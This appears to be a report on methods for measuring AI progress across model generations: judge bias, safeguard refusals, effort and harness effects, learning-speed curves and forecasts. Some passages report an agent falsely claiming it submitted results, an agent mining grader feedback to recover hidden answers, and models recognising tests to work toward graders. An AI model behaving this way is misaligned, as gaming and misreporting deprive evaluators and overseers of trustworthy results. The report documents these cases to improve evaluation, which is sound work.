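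Familiarity may explain much of this preference. On average, judges assigned about twice as much probability to each token in answers from their own family as to each token in answers from other families. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for this difference, the estimated preference shrank by 61%.

A judge model's bias towards its own family cancels out when an evaluator subtracts one generation's score from another's, but only if the judge favours both generations equally. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5, an open model that reads images, tends to favour its own successors, which inherit much of its training process. A judge like that would exaggerate progress within the family.

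Research on emotional support, a field without answer keys, shows how large the effect can be between adjacent generations. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as their main judge, so it graded its own conversations as well as Sonnet 4.5's. One of the qualities they measured, on a ten-point scale, was whether a model holds back advice that nobody asked for. These are the gains from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 on the same conversations:

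| Judge | Gain |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | +1.00 |
| GLM-5 | +0.38 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the gain is partly real but that Sonnet 4.6 substantially inflated it. The correct figure is unknown because the two outside judges also differ by 0.62 points.

Judge models don't favour their own family in every test. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) used GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 to grade agents' explanations of how parts of a neural network work. Each judge gave its own family slightly higher marks on one measure, but not on the other after adjusting for Gemini's general leniency. The study used the lower of the two judges' marks for each example, so neither judge could raise a score alone.

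The simplest check on a ladder is to have judges from at least two other vendors regrade the saved answers. This would be worth doing for AstaBench because a Claude model graded the category that accounted for almost all of Opus 4.7's gain.

### Refusals and safeguards

Safeguards can lower a score without any change in the model. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 differs from Claude Fable 5.2 only in having more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. If refusals count as failures, the two could score very differently on a biology test.

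Outside testers measured the effect on earlier Fable models. When the safeguards block a request, an evaluator can record a failure or let an older Claude model answer instead. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the testing company Vals AI published Fable 5's scores both ways. Vals AI did the same for Fable 5.1:

| Model and test | Older model answers blocked requests | Blocked requests count as failures |
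|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 93.2% | 55.6% |
| Fable 5, Vals Index (mixed professional tasks) | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 85.0% | 79.0% |

Neither column measures Fable 5's own ability. In the first column, Claude Opus 4.8 gave about 40% of the correct answers credited to Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, so a ladder comparing the two models would compare Opus 4.8 with itself on those questions.

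If a share *r* of the questions goes to the older model, and the newer one would have gained as much on them as on the rest, then

measured gain = (1 − *r*) × true gain

Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded Opus 4.8 taking over from Fable 5 on about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions, so the index would understate Fable 5's gain by about 8%. GPQA Diamond would understate it by about 40%. Anthropic's average of under 5% of sessions is a poor guide to how often this happens in scientific tests, because they contain far more of the questions that trigger the safeguards.

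Refusals can also come partway through an analysis. On most of the biology benchmarks run by the software company LatchBio, the majority of Fable 5.1's refusals came after it had started work. In the median such run, the model had written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands before the refusal. In 40% of these runs, it had opened a file in a format common for single-cell data, so the data may have triggered the block. An evaluator who only checks whether the model accepts the prompts would miss these refusals.

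Vendors can change a model's safeguards without changing its name. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and later re-released it with a new cybersecurity filter. Mercor, which tests models on professional work, then scored it at 54.8% on its software test, about 10 points below its score at the June launch. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3%, so the new filter cut the gap between the two models roughly in half. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August. A biology score from before that change may therefore be much lower than a later one for the same model.

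Evaluators should therefore record the date of each run. If they leave out refused tasks, they should report how many tasks remain, because the refused ones may be unusually hard or easy. Anthropic lets biomedical research organizations apply for access to Mythos 5.2. An evaluator with access could run it and Fable 5.2 on the same tasks to measure the effect of the safeguards directly.

### Retired models

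When evaluators fix a faulty task or grader, they need to rerun every model affected, but vendors may have retired the older ones. In May 2026, Huang and colleagues could no longer use Anthropic's interface to access five Claude models released between February 2024 and February 2025, or Google's to access Gemini 1.5 and 2.0. This left them with only one generation of Claude Haiku and one of Gemini, so they couldn't measure progress in either.

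Model retirement doesn't consistently favour older or newer models, but it can also make the model used as a judge unavailable. Huang and colleagues tested whether older judges would rank the models differently, but had to use OpenAI models because the older Claude models were no longer available. If the judge used for a capability ladder is retired, evaluators can't grade the next model in the same way. An open-weight judge avoids this problem because evaluators can keep a copy.

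### Conduct during the test

If a grader trusts an agent's own account of its work, false claims can raise the score. A grader who read only the final message might have passed the heated plate runs in which Claude Opus 5.5 falsely reported submitting its results. If a newer model makes fewer false claims than its predecessor, such a grader will understate its progress. Graders can prevent this by checking each claimed result against the files and the command log.

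A model's habits can change while its ability stays the same. Huang and colleagues found the largest drop between adjacent generations in GPT-5, which scored 2.44 points lower than GPT-4.1 on holding back unwanted advice. The average over all nine qualities fell by only 0.32 points, so the change was easy to miss in the overall score. Instructing GPT-5 to listen and to advise only when asked raised its score for holding back advice by 3.46 points, to above GPT-4.1's default level. The score also rose when GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 were the judges, but by only 1.67 and 1.50 points.

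A model that recognises a benchmark may also work towards the grader instead of the stated task. Kimi K3.1 Pro appears to know hidden grading rules, which would make this possible. Li and Ho's GeneBench-Pro uses a cover story that its data are real, which may reduce this risk. An evaluator could measure the effect by running the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test, such as a benchmark's name in a file path. If removing the signs lowers the newer model's score more than the older one's, part of the measured gain depends on recognising the test.

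## How can a gain be divided between the model and its settings?

When a newer model scored higher but also ran at a higher effort setting, the two scores can't show how much of the gain came from the model. An evaluator also needs to know what each model would have scored at the other's setting.

It helps to write the score as S(m, h, e), where m is the model, h is the harness and e is the reasoning effort, with the tasks and the grader fixed. The model effect is the change in S when only m changes:

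model effect = S(new, h, e) − S(old, h, e)

If this difference depends on h or e, the model interacts with its settings. On CORE-Bench Hard, for example, moving from Claude Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 lowered the score by 8.9 points in CORE-Agent and raised it by 35.6 points in Claude Code. Each change is a correct model effect for its own harness.

Measuring whether a change of settings helps one model more than another requires testing both models under both settings. *DeltaScience* (2026), a test of agents on scientific problems, compares a change of harness with changes of model. Moving HY4 from the CodeBuddy harness to the DSH harness raised its score by 11.0 points. HY4 scored 5.1 points higher than the smaller HY4 Flash in CodeBuddy and 6.0 points higher than a DeepSeek model in DSH. The change of harness made a larger difference than either change of model, but these comparisons don't show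 whether HY4 Flash would also have gained 11 points from DSH.

### One gain, two orders

Weston and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on the heated plate at two settings each, which gives all four combinations. These are the interval scores on the 38 tasks with missing physics, where lower is better:

| Model | Default | Highest setting tested |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1.39 (no thinking) | 1.33 (32,000-token thinking budget) |
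| Sonnet 5.5 | 0.75 (high effort) | 0.097 (max effort) |

From the top left to the bottom right, the score improves about 14-fold. Taking base-10 logarithms turns ratios into differences that add up, so the whole gain is log(1.39/0.097) = 1.16. The credit each change receives depends on which one comes first:

| Order | Credit to the new model | Credit to effort |
|---|---|---|
| Change the model, then the effort | 0.27 | 0.89 |
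| Change the effort, then the model | 1.14 | 0.02 |
| Average of the two orders | 0.70 | 0.45 |

The new model alone adds 0.27 and more effort alone adds 0.02. The remaining 0.87, three quarters of the gain, appears only when both change. The new model therefore receives 23% of the credit if the model is changed first and 98% if effort is raised first.

The average in the last row is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a group produces. *Compositional RL* (2026) lists the four conditions that only this rule meets: the shares add up to the whole, interchangeable members get equal shares, a member who never makes a difference gets nothing, and when two games are combined, each member's share is the sum of its shares in the two. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) uses the rule to divide a gain between better formatting and better answers. *Is there "Secret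 Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) uses it to divide differences between models among scale, industry-wide progress and individual companies' methods.

With two factors, the Shapley value of each is its effect alone plus half the interaction. Adding the harness as a third factor would require testing eight combinations and averaging over the six orders in which the factors can be changed.

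### Why no split is the true one

The Shapley value divides the interaction equally because it gives the same weight to changing the model first and changing the setting first. Nothing in the four scores justifies that weighting, and a particular laboratory usually cares about only one order. A laboratory that runs every model at its default setting would see a 1.9-fold improvement from switching to Sonnet 5.5, while one that always uses the highest setting would see a 14-fold improvement. The geometric mean of about 5-fold is far from what either laboratory would see.

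Dividing a gain into shares can also hide that it depended on combining changes. On CORE-Bench Hard, moving from Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent to Opus 4.5 in Claude Code raised the score by 26.7 points, and the Shapley values for the model and the harness are about 13 points each. Yet either change alone would have lowered the score by 8.9 points. *CO-GRAFT* (2026) reports a similar case for a search agent divided into four roles. Training the reasoning role of a small Llama model added 0.1 points when the other roles were left unchanged, but its Shapley value was 10.3, almost all of it from combinations with other trained roles.

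The split also depends on the scale. If the gain is measured in plain differences in interval score instead of logarithms, the new Sonnet's average share of it rises from 61% to 72%.

Even the direction of the interaction can change from one pair of models to another. The following scores for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 come from multiplying each model's default score by the ratios that Weston and colleagues published:

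| Effort label | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 | Fable's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 0.77 | 0.11 | 7× |
| High | 0.27 | 0.020 | 13× |
| Max | 0.033 | 0.028 | 1.2× |

More effort widened the gap between the two Sonnets but nearly closed the gap between Opus and Fable at max effort. The harness's input limit probably reduced Fable's lead in the last row, and part of Fable's lead in every row may come from its higher tier.

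One way to divide a gain is to estimate what the newer model would score using only as many tokens as the older one. Toby Ord does this for two older Claude models in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), treating Sonnet 3.7 as the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5 with added reasoning training. On a set of hard competition mathematics problems, Ord estimates that Sonnet 3.7 would score 6 points higher than Sonnet 3.5 with the same number of tokens. Reasoning up to 30 times as long added another 28 points, so Ord attributes 82% of the gain to longer reasoning. That share is 63% on GPQA Diamond and 92% on another mathematics test.

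Ord's method changes the model first, so it attributes the whole interaction between model and effort to effort. If Sonnet 3.5 could have gained nothing from a larger token budget, changing effort first would attribute all 34 points to training, and the Shapley value would attribute 20.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* makes the same assumption about the two models but finds a roughly even split. It measures each gain as the extra training compute that would have produced it, and it attributes all of Sonnet 3.7's improvement without extended thinking to training. Even in that mode, Sonnet 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as Sonnet 3.5, so part of the gain that Epoch AI credits to training comes from longer output.

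### Settings that don't correspond

The example of the two Sonnets has a more basic problem, because its columns don't hold effort fixed. In the first column, only Sonnet 5.5 uses extended thinking. In the second, Sonnet 4.5 has a cap on its thinking tokens, while Sonnet 5.5 has an effort label. Sonnet 4.5's output rose about 1.5-fold between the columns, compared with about 32-fold for Sonnet 5.5. The credit for raising the effort first may be only 0.02 because Sonnet 4.5's effort hardly rose.

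Weston and colleagues also ran the default settings three times per task but the higher settings only once. The ratio between Sonnet 5.5's two scores has an interval from 5.4 to 11. Varying the ratio across that interval, with everything else fixed, would move the new model's average credit only between about 0.62 and 0.78, so chance affects the division much less than the choice of order does.

Comparing models at the same setting label would not fully solve the problem, because models differ in how much they write at the same label. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 are closest in length at medium, where they write about 3,500 and 4,100 tokens, so the 7-fold lead there is the fairest single comparison of the two. An evaluator could look for settings at which the two Sonnets write about the same amount, but Sonnet 4.5 may not think for as long as Sonnet 5.5 at any setting.

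### Is using more effort a capability?

If Sonnet 5.5 can use 86,000 tokens to produce a good measurement and Sonnet 4.5 can't, it seems natural to credit the newer model with that ability. Training must have produced it, because extra tokens don't help every model. The open model Gemma 4 31B wrote ten times as much on the heated plate with thinking switched on, but did no better.

McFadyen and colleagues likewise conclude that recent models use compute more productively. One sign is that newer models apparently get more out of a single long attempt. The analysis compared one long attempt with ten independent attempts that split the same token budget, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. On all five benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from splitting the budget than older ones did. On FrontierMath, the three newest of the six models did worse with ten short attempts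 than with one long one, though the test had only 12 tasks.

A vendor's choice of defaults also affects how much of a gain is attributed to the model and how much to effort. Weston and colleagues suggest that Anthropic has made high-effort behaviour the default in Fable 5.2. If Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 with xhigh as its default, results that now count as the effect of effort would have counted as the model's in a ladder of default scores.

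The argument against counting gains from extra reasoning is that the buyer pays for the reasoning on every task, whereas a vendor pays for training once and spreads the cost over every use. Sonnet 5.5 cost 7 cents per run at its default setting and $1.61 at max, 23 times as much. Ord argues that gains of this kind are less valuable than gains from training because the vendor can't recover the cost through volume.

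Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that the burden may not last. It estimates, very roughly, that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. On FrontierMath, a score of about 27% took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. Because GPT-5.2 has a higher price per token, the cost fell only about 3-fold in those eight months, or about 5-fold a year. Epoch AI concedes that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do especially well on them.

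Redwood Research proposes measuring an AI system's cost as a fraction of what a person would cost for the same task. By this standard, a model that uses twice as many tokens on a task twice as long hasn't become more expensive. On the heated plate the tasks stay the same size, so the 23-fold increase is a real rise in the cost of getting a better answer. That cost may still be small, since $1.61 buys about one minute of a scientist's time at $100 an hour.

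The ability to use more effort is best counted as part of the model's capability, since extra tokens don't help a model that lacks it. But a score at maximum effort should be reported with its price, because a buyer who can't afford that setting won't get the same result. Likewise, a model that makes better use of a search tool has improved, even if the improvement doesn't show in a harness without one.

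### The smallest useful set of runs

A claim that the model improved requires only that the newer model does better than the older one under the same settings, and still does better when those settings change. The evaluator doesn't have to divide the gain. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* describes the minimum test as a grid of two models and two harnesses, with the same task order, environment, grading script, interface settings and stopping rules. The same design works for effort. The evaluator runs both models at low and high effort in one harness, on the same tasks and with equal numbers of runs, and records the tokens used.

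If the newer model leads at both settings, the evaluator can say that it improved in that harness. Sonnet 5.5 does lead at both on the heated plate, though the settings were mismatched. If a different model leads at each setting, as happened with the two harnesses on CORE-Bench Hard, the evaluator has to name the setting when claiming an improvement.

An apparent change of sign needs checking. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* tested three models in three harnesses and found that the order of two models changed in six of nine comparisons. The leads were only 0.5 to 5 points, on 100 tasks with two runs each, so many of the reversals could be chance. Interactions are harder to measure than average effects. If the four scores in a two-by-two grid have independent errors of the same size, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of the average model effect,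 so measuring it as precisely would take four times as many runs.

The published costs of the four Sonnet configurations are $0.32, $0.39, $0.07 and $1.61 per run, which total $2.39. Running each configuration three times on the 38 tasks would therefore cost about $270. Weston and colleagues' existing runs account for about $120 of that, and the missing runs would cost about $150 more. But Sonnet 4.5 has passed its retirement date, so the missing runs now depend on Amazon's platform still serving the model.

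Testing a claim that also covers a second harness takes eight configurations and would cost about $550 if the second harness used a similar number of tokens. An evaluator with less money could use only four configurations by running both models at low effort in one harness and at high effort in another. But if the newer model lost its lead, the evaluator couldn't tell whether the harness or the effort was responsible.

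Longer scientific tasks cost far more. BixBench3 averages $43 per attempt, so running four configurations three times on each of its 20 tasks would cost about $10,000.

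## Do ladders show how fast progress is, and can they predict the next model?

A ladder can show that successive models improved quickly on one set of tasks, but the rate depends on what the evaluator measures. Most ladders are also too short to predict the next score with any precision. A trend line through four GPT generations on GeneBench-Pro, OpenAI's test of genomic analysis, would have forecast 39% for GPT-6 Astra, with a 95% range from 12% to 75%.

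One widely applicable measure of speed would be how fast an agent improves at a task while working on it. In *EdgeBench*, Zhu, Zhou, Qin and colleagues at ByteDance (2026) report that this learning speed doubles about every three months.

### Twelve hours on one task

EdgeBench has 134 tasks, of which 39 are in science and machine learning. The rest involve software, optimization, office work, formal mathematics and games. Recorded human effort averages 57 hours per task, and an agent gets 12. The agent can test its work freely and submit it many times to a hidden grader, which returns a score or other feedback. The model's weights don't change during a run, so "learning" here means using the files, notes and feedback from earlier in the run.

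In one science task, the agent has to reproduce the analysis from the paper that announced the first detection of gravitational waves. GPT-5.5 submitted 224 versions in one run, and its best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 out of 100. Only 27 of those versions raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. The largest jump came after feedback on one weak part of the answer, the speed and separation of the two black holes.

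Single runs are often as uneven as this one, but the average best score over all 134 tasks follows a smooth curve:

S(t) = Smax / (1 + (tmid/t)^β)

Here *t* is the time elapsed, Smax is the ceiling, tmid is the time when the score reaches half the ceiling, and β sets how steeply the score rises. GPT-5.5, for example, averaged 36.8 after 2 hours, 44.5 after 6 and 48.4 after 12. A ceiling of 59, a midpoint of 50 minutes and a β of 0.57 reproduce all six of its published averages to within a quarter of a point. With those values, another 12 hours would add only about 3 points.

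### Where the curve comes from

Zhu and colleagues think of a task as many small pieces of score, where each piece the agent has already won makes others easier to win. A calibrated model, for example, makes it easier to search for better parameters. Let *x* be the share of the ceiling reached so far. Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and slow at the end because little remains. The simplest equation with both properties is

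dx/d log t = βx(1 − x)

Dividing both sides by x(1 − x) and integrating gives

log[x/(1 − x)] = β log(t/tmid)

and solving for *x* gives the curve above. The derivation depends on several assumptions:

- The help that flows from won pieces to the remaining ones depends only on how much score is in each group, so there are no bottlenecks.
- Each piece is a small part of the score.
- Each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching needed, so progress depends on the logarithm of time.
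- Tasks have similar midpoints and speeds, so the average of many curves keeps the same shape.

The last assumption seems doubtful for such varied tasks, which took experts up to 320 hours. Zhu and colleagues themselves list bottlenecks and differing midpoints among the reasons the law could fail.

The close fit (R² = 0.998) is weak support for this explanation. A best-so-far score can never fall, and averaging over many tasks smooths it, so almost any flexible S-shaped curve will fit well. Three other S-shaped curves had typical errors of 0.398 to 0.404 points, barely worse than this curve's 0.390.

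The curve is more useful for forecasting within a run. When Zhu and colleagues fitted it to the first 6.5 hours, it predicted the remaining 5.5 hours with a typical error below 1 point for all five models tested. But forecasting a new model's results this way would require knowing its ceiling, midpoint and β in advance.

### Does learning speed double every three months?

Zhu and colleagues compared generations on 18 tasks, chosen because all the models scored about the same at their first attempt, roughly 7 points on average. They defined learning speed as the average gain over the next two hours. Starting from similar scores reduces the advantage of a model with more prior knowledge of the subject.

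GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, learned about eight times as fast as GPT-5-Codex, which came out 221 days earlier. That is three doublings, or one about every 74 days. The three-month doubling time comes from a line fitted to the two best models at each date. At that slower rate, learning speed would have risen only about 5.4-fold in 221 days.

Part of the rise may come from starting with GPT-5-Codex, a specialised coding model, because Zhu and colleagues drew the 18 tasks from the whole benchmark. That mix of tasks also means that the doubling time is not a result about science. A score that starts at 7 can rise by at most 93 points, so if the gain grew eightfold, GPT-5-Codex gained at most about 12 points. An error of a point or two in that gain would noticeably change the ratio. The ceiling also means that the gain can't keep doubling for long on these tasks.

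GPT models ran in OpenAI's Codex harness and all the others in Claude Code, so the fitted trend combines differences between models with differences between harnesses. The comparison from GPT-5-Codex to GPT-5.5 at least stays within one family and one product. The two-hour limit may also have made the trend less steep, since AISI found a steeper trend with a larger budget on hacking challenges.

There is good evidence that agents learn during a run and don't just get lucky with more attempts. Zhu and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 for 12 hours on each of 17 tasks, either in one continuous run or in six separate two-hour attempts. The continuous run scored 43.0, compared with 36.1 for the best of the separate attempts.

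Feedback also gives agents a way to raise their scores without doing the science. While developing a task about fluid flow, ByteDance found that an agent had used the errors reported for more than 400 submissions to work out the hidden answers. It scored a perfect 1.000, while the best submission based on physics scored 0.165. ByteDance revised or removed the tasks on which it found such tricks. If newer models are better at finding the remaining tricks, their scores will overstate how fast they learn.

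### One generation apart on the science tasks

EdgeBench also includes a short GPT ladder on the full set of tasks. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026 and GPT-5.5 on 23 April, seven weeks later:

| Model | All tasks, 2 hours | All tasks, 6 hours | All tasks, 12 hours | Science tasks, 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 36.5 | 39.3 | 33.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 44.5 | 48.4 | 44.3 |

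GPT-5.5 scored 10.8 points higher than GPT-5.4 on the science tasks. Interruptions in OpenAI's service may account for some of that gap, because GPT-5.4's runs had far more of them, especially after the first six hours. But across all tasks, GPT-5.5 already led by 8.0 points at six hours and by 9.1 at twelve, so the later interruptions explain little of the gap.

The size of the improvement depends on whether it is measured by score or by time. After two hours, GPT-5.5's score was 24% higher than GPT-5.4's. In the same runs, GPT-5.4 needed just over six hours to reach GPT-5.5's two-hour score, so GPT-5.5 got there about three times as fast.

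Scores also depend on the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. On 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 5.8 points higher after two hours with a window of 1 million tokens than with 200,000, and 4.4 points higher after twelve hours. A new model released with a longer window could therefore gain several points from the window alone. Differences in window length also complicate comparisons between vendors. In the main experiment, Opus 4.8 had the longer window and finished 2.9 points ahead of GPT-5.5, which was limited to 256,000 tokens.

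### Forecasting GPT-6 Astra from earlier scores

GeneBench-Pro can be used to test whether earlier models' scores predict the next model's, because Li and Ho ran four GPT generations in the same harness and OpenAI later published a score for GPT-6 Astra.

A straight line through pass rates could eventually predict a score above 100%. Forecasters avoid this by fitting the line to log-odds instead. For a pass rate *p*, the log-odds are ln[p/(1 − p)], which is 0 at 50% and has no upper or lower limit. A steady rise in log-odds gives an S-shaped curve when converted back to pass rates.

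| Model | Date | Pass rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4.9% | −2.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 8.9% | −2.33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 12.0% | −1.99 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | end of June 2026 | 28.7% | −0.91 |

Sol's date is approximate, based on the month in which Li and Ho published its score. The best-fitting line rises by 0.30 a month. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. On that date the line reaches −0.45, or 39%. Dating Sol to mid-June instead would raise the forecast to 42%.

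Four points leave a lot of room for error. The standard 95% prediction interval, which reflects how far the points lie from the line, runs from 12% to 75%. The forecast also changes with the choice of models:

| Scores used for the line | Forecast for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, 5.4, 5.5 and 5.6 Sol | 39% |
| The same, with GPT-5.6 Terra instead of Sol | 33% |
| The same, with GPT-5.6 Luna instead of Sol | 24% |
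| GPT-5.2, 5.4 and 5.5 only | 27% |
| GPT-5.5 and 5.6 Sol only | 53% |

Changing only which GPT-5.6 tier is used moves the forecast by 15 points. Sol is the natural choice for predicting a flagship, but GPT-5.2, 5.4 and 5.5 came out before OpenAI split its range into three tiers, so Sol may not be their equivalent. A line through those three earlier models gives 18.5% for the end of June, about 10 points below Sol's score.

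OpenAI reported 37.1% for GPT-6 Astra, only 2 points below the four-model forecast. But the same table gives Sol a higher score than it had in June, and a footnote identifies the test as version 13, so the later scores can't simply extend the June ladder.

Comparing the gains avoids most of this problem. From Sol to Astra, the log-odds rose by 0.21, while the line predicted about three times as much, 0.65. Adding the actual gain to Sol's June score gives about 33%, so the forecast was 6 points too high. Even Vellum's figures, which show a larger improvement, give a gain of only 0.41. The forecast looked accurate mainly because the change in the test made up for slower progress.

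### The same two models on other tests

A forecast from one test also says little about the next. OpenAI's launch table compares Sol and Astra on several scientific tests:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| LifeSciBench | 59.9% | 60.3% | 0.02 |
| MedChemBench (internal) | 47.4% | 49.3% | 0.08 |
| GeneBench-Pro | 32.3% | 37.1% | 0.21 |
| GPQA Diamond | 94.6% | 96.0% | 0.31 |
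| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 22.4% | 64.6% | 1.84 |

The gain on Terminal-Bench-Science was almost nine times as large as on GeneBench-Pro. The apparent progress of scientific agents over about two months depends on the test used, and ranges from what seems a huge step on Terminal-Bench-Science to no apparent change on LifeSciBench.

The large gain did not continue at the same pace either. A line through the Sol and Astra scores on Terminal-Bench-Science predicts about 94% for 17 November, when GPT-6.2 Astra came out, but the 9-point gain that Newsroom America reported would put the new model at about 74%. The new model also costs much less, an improvement that a forecast of scores alone leaves out.

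### What is general and what belongs to the vendor

If one underlying ability determined every score, a ladder on any test would predict progress on all the others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines how close this is to the truth by applying principal component analysis to a large table of models and benchmarks. This method finds weighted sums of the benchmark scores that account for as much of the difference between models as possible.

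The first component accounted for about half the variance. Its weights were all positive, so a model that scores high on it tends to do well on everything, from science questions to programming. Epoch AI calls this component general capability.

The second component was much smaller. It gave positive weights to tests of agents, such as office tasks and computer use, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". Epoch AI describes this component as only borderline significant. Epoch AI also filled in the many scores missing from the table using similar models, which could have strengthened or weakened the pattern.

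Epoch AI considers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, a single ability underlies many skills, so improving it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the skills are separate, but vendors work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

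In a deep world, a new Claude model's gains on one scientific test should largely carry over to another. In a contingent world, they depend on what Anthropic chose to train for, and its past choices are little help in forecasting OpenAI's next ones. The uneven gains from Sol to Astra are easier to explain in a contingent world, although some of the unevenness could come from differences in how the tests score partial success.

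A ladder from one vendor therefore can't show how fast the whole industry is progressing. The models in Epoch AI's analysis are old, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 among the newest it names. OpenAI has since worked hard on agents and Anthropic on mathematics, so the vendor-specific component may now be smaller or different in kind.

### The wider pace in late 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, 39 at the time of the Claudiness analysis, which reduces the influence of any one of them. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* reports a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with 169 for the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra. A week later, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record.

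Within the GPT family, this is a gain of about 5 points in 75 days, or 24 points a year. At the earlier rate, the gain would have been about 3 points. Progress on a broad set of tests was therefore at least as fast as before, even though progress on GeneBench-Pro slowed from Sol to Astra. But a 2-point difference on a single step is too little to establish that progress has sped up.

Choosing a tier is still difficult with an index. METR graphed Anthropic's models on a similar scale, including some that Anthropic had not released, with a trend of 29 points a year. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew the graph in several ways and found that the scores also fit a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a tier above Opus, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. The exercise was quick and informal, but the difference between a jump and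 a steeper trend matters for forecasts, because a one-off jump from a larger tier won't recur with every release, while a steeper trend would continue.

### Do the gains carry over into research?

The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI's staff, who use agents for AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often those agents finish a task without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

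These figures compare two months, not two models, so they don't form a capability ladder. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. They may have assigned harder work as they came to trust the agents, which would hide some of the improvement, or learned which tasks agents do well and assigned more of those, which would exaggerate it. The months also differed in how much researchers used agents. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher's daily use was worth $2,400 in October, 62% more than in September.

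The gains are still of the same order as on GeneBench-Pro. In log-odds, the two success rates rose by 1.0 and 1.3. The rise on GeneBench-Pro from GPT-5.4 (released in March) to GPT-6 Astra (released in September) was about 1.6, after adjusting for the change in the test. Because the work and the grading were completely different, this comparison can only check the rough size of the gains.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in real research. Naam used ECI scores to estimate METR-style time horizons, the length of task that a model completes with a given success rate. At 80% success, these estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data for matching models, and 41 times as long as in Google's. For the best models on 1 September, Naam's estimate was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal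 figure, which implies an internal figure of about 12 minutes.

The choice of 80% has a large effect on this result. OpenAI's two task lengths are enough for a rough calculation, which fits a line to log-odds against the logarithm of task length, taking the middle of each range as 2.8 and 5.7 hours:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
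| Implied horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The horizon at 50% success grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, but the horizon at 80% hardly grew. The 80% figures are very uncertain because they lie far below the length of the shortest tasks in the data, but the October figure is close to Naam's 12 minutes. They also fit Naam's finding that the 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecast. Agents may have become much better at long tasks while still failing too many short ones.

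Agents may also fall short of an 80% success rate because some of the tasks researchers give them are impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to succeed on 80% overall. Benchmark designers try to remove impossible tasks, so a benchmark would give a longer horizon than researchers' own tasks even if the agent were equally good at both.

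Task length is only part of what makes research hard for an agent. Between August and mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. A laboratory whose work resembles these coding tasks would benefit far less than one would expect from the average. The same is likely true of biologists and chemists, whose work may resemble neither kind of task.

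Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". OpenAI could make its own figures easier to interpret by saving a sample of the tasks its researchers assign, along with the files each task needs, and running several generations of GPT on them. This capability ladder, made of real research work, would separate improvement in the models from changes in what people ask them to do.
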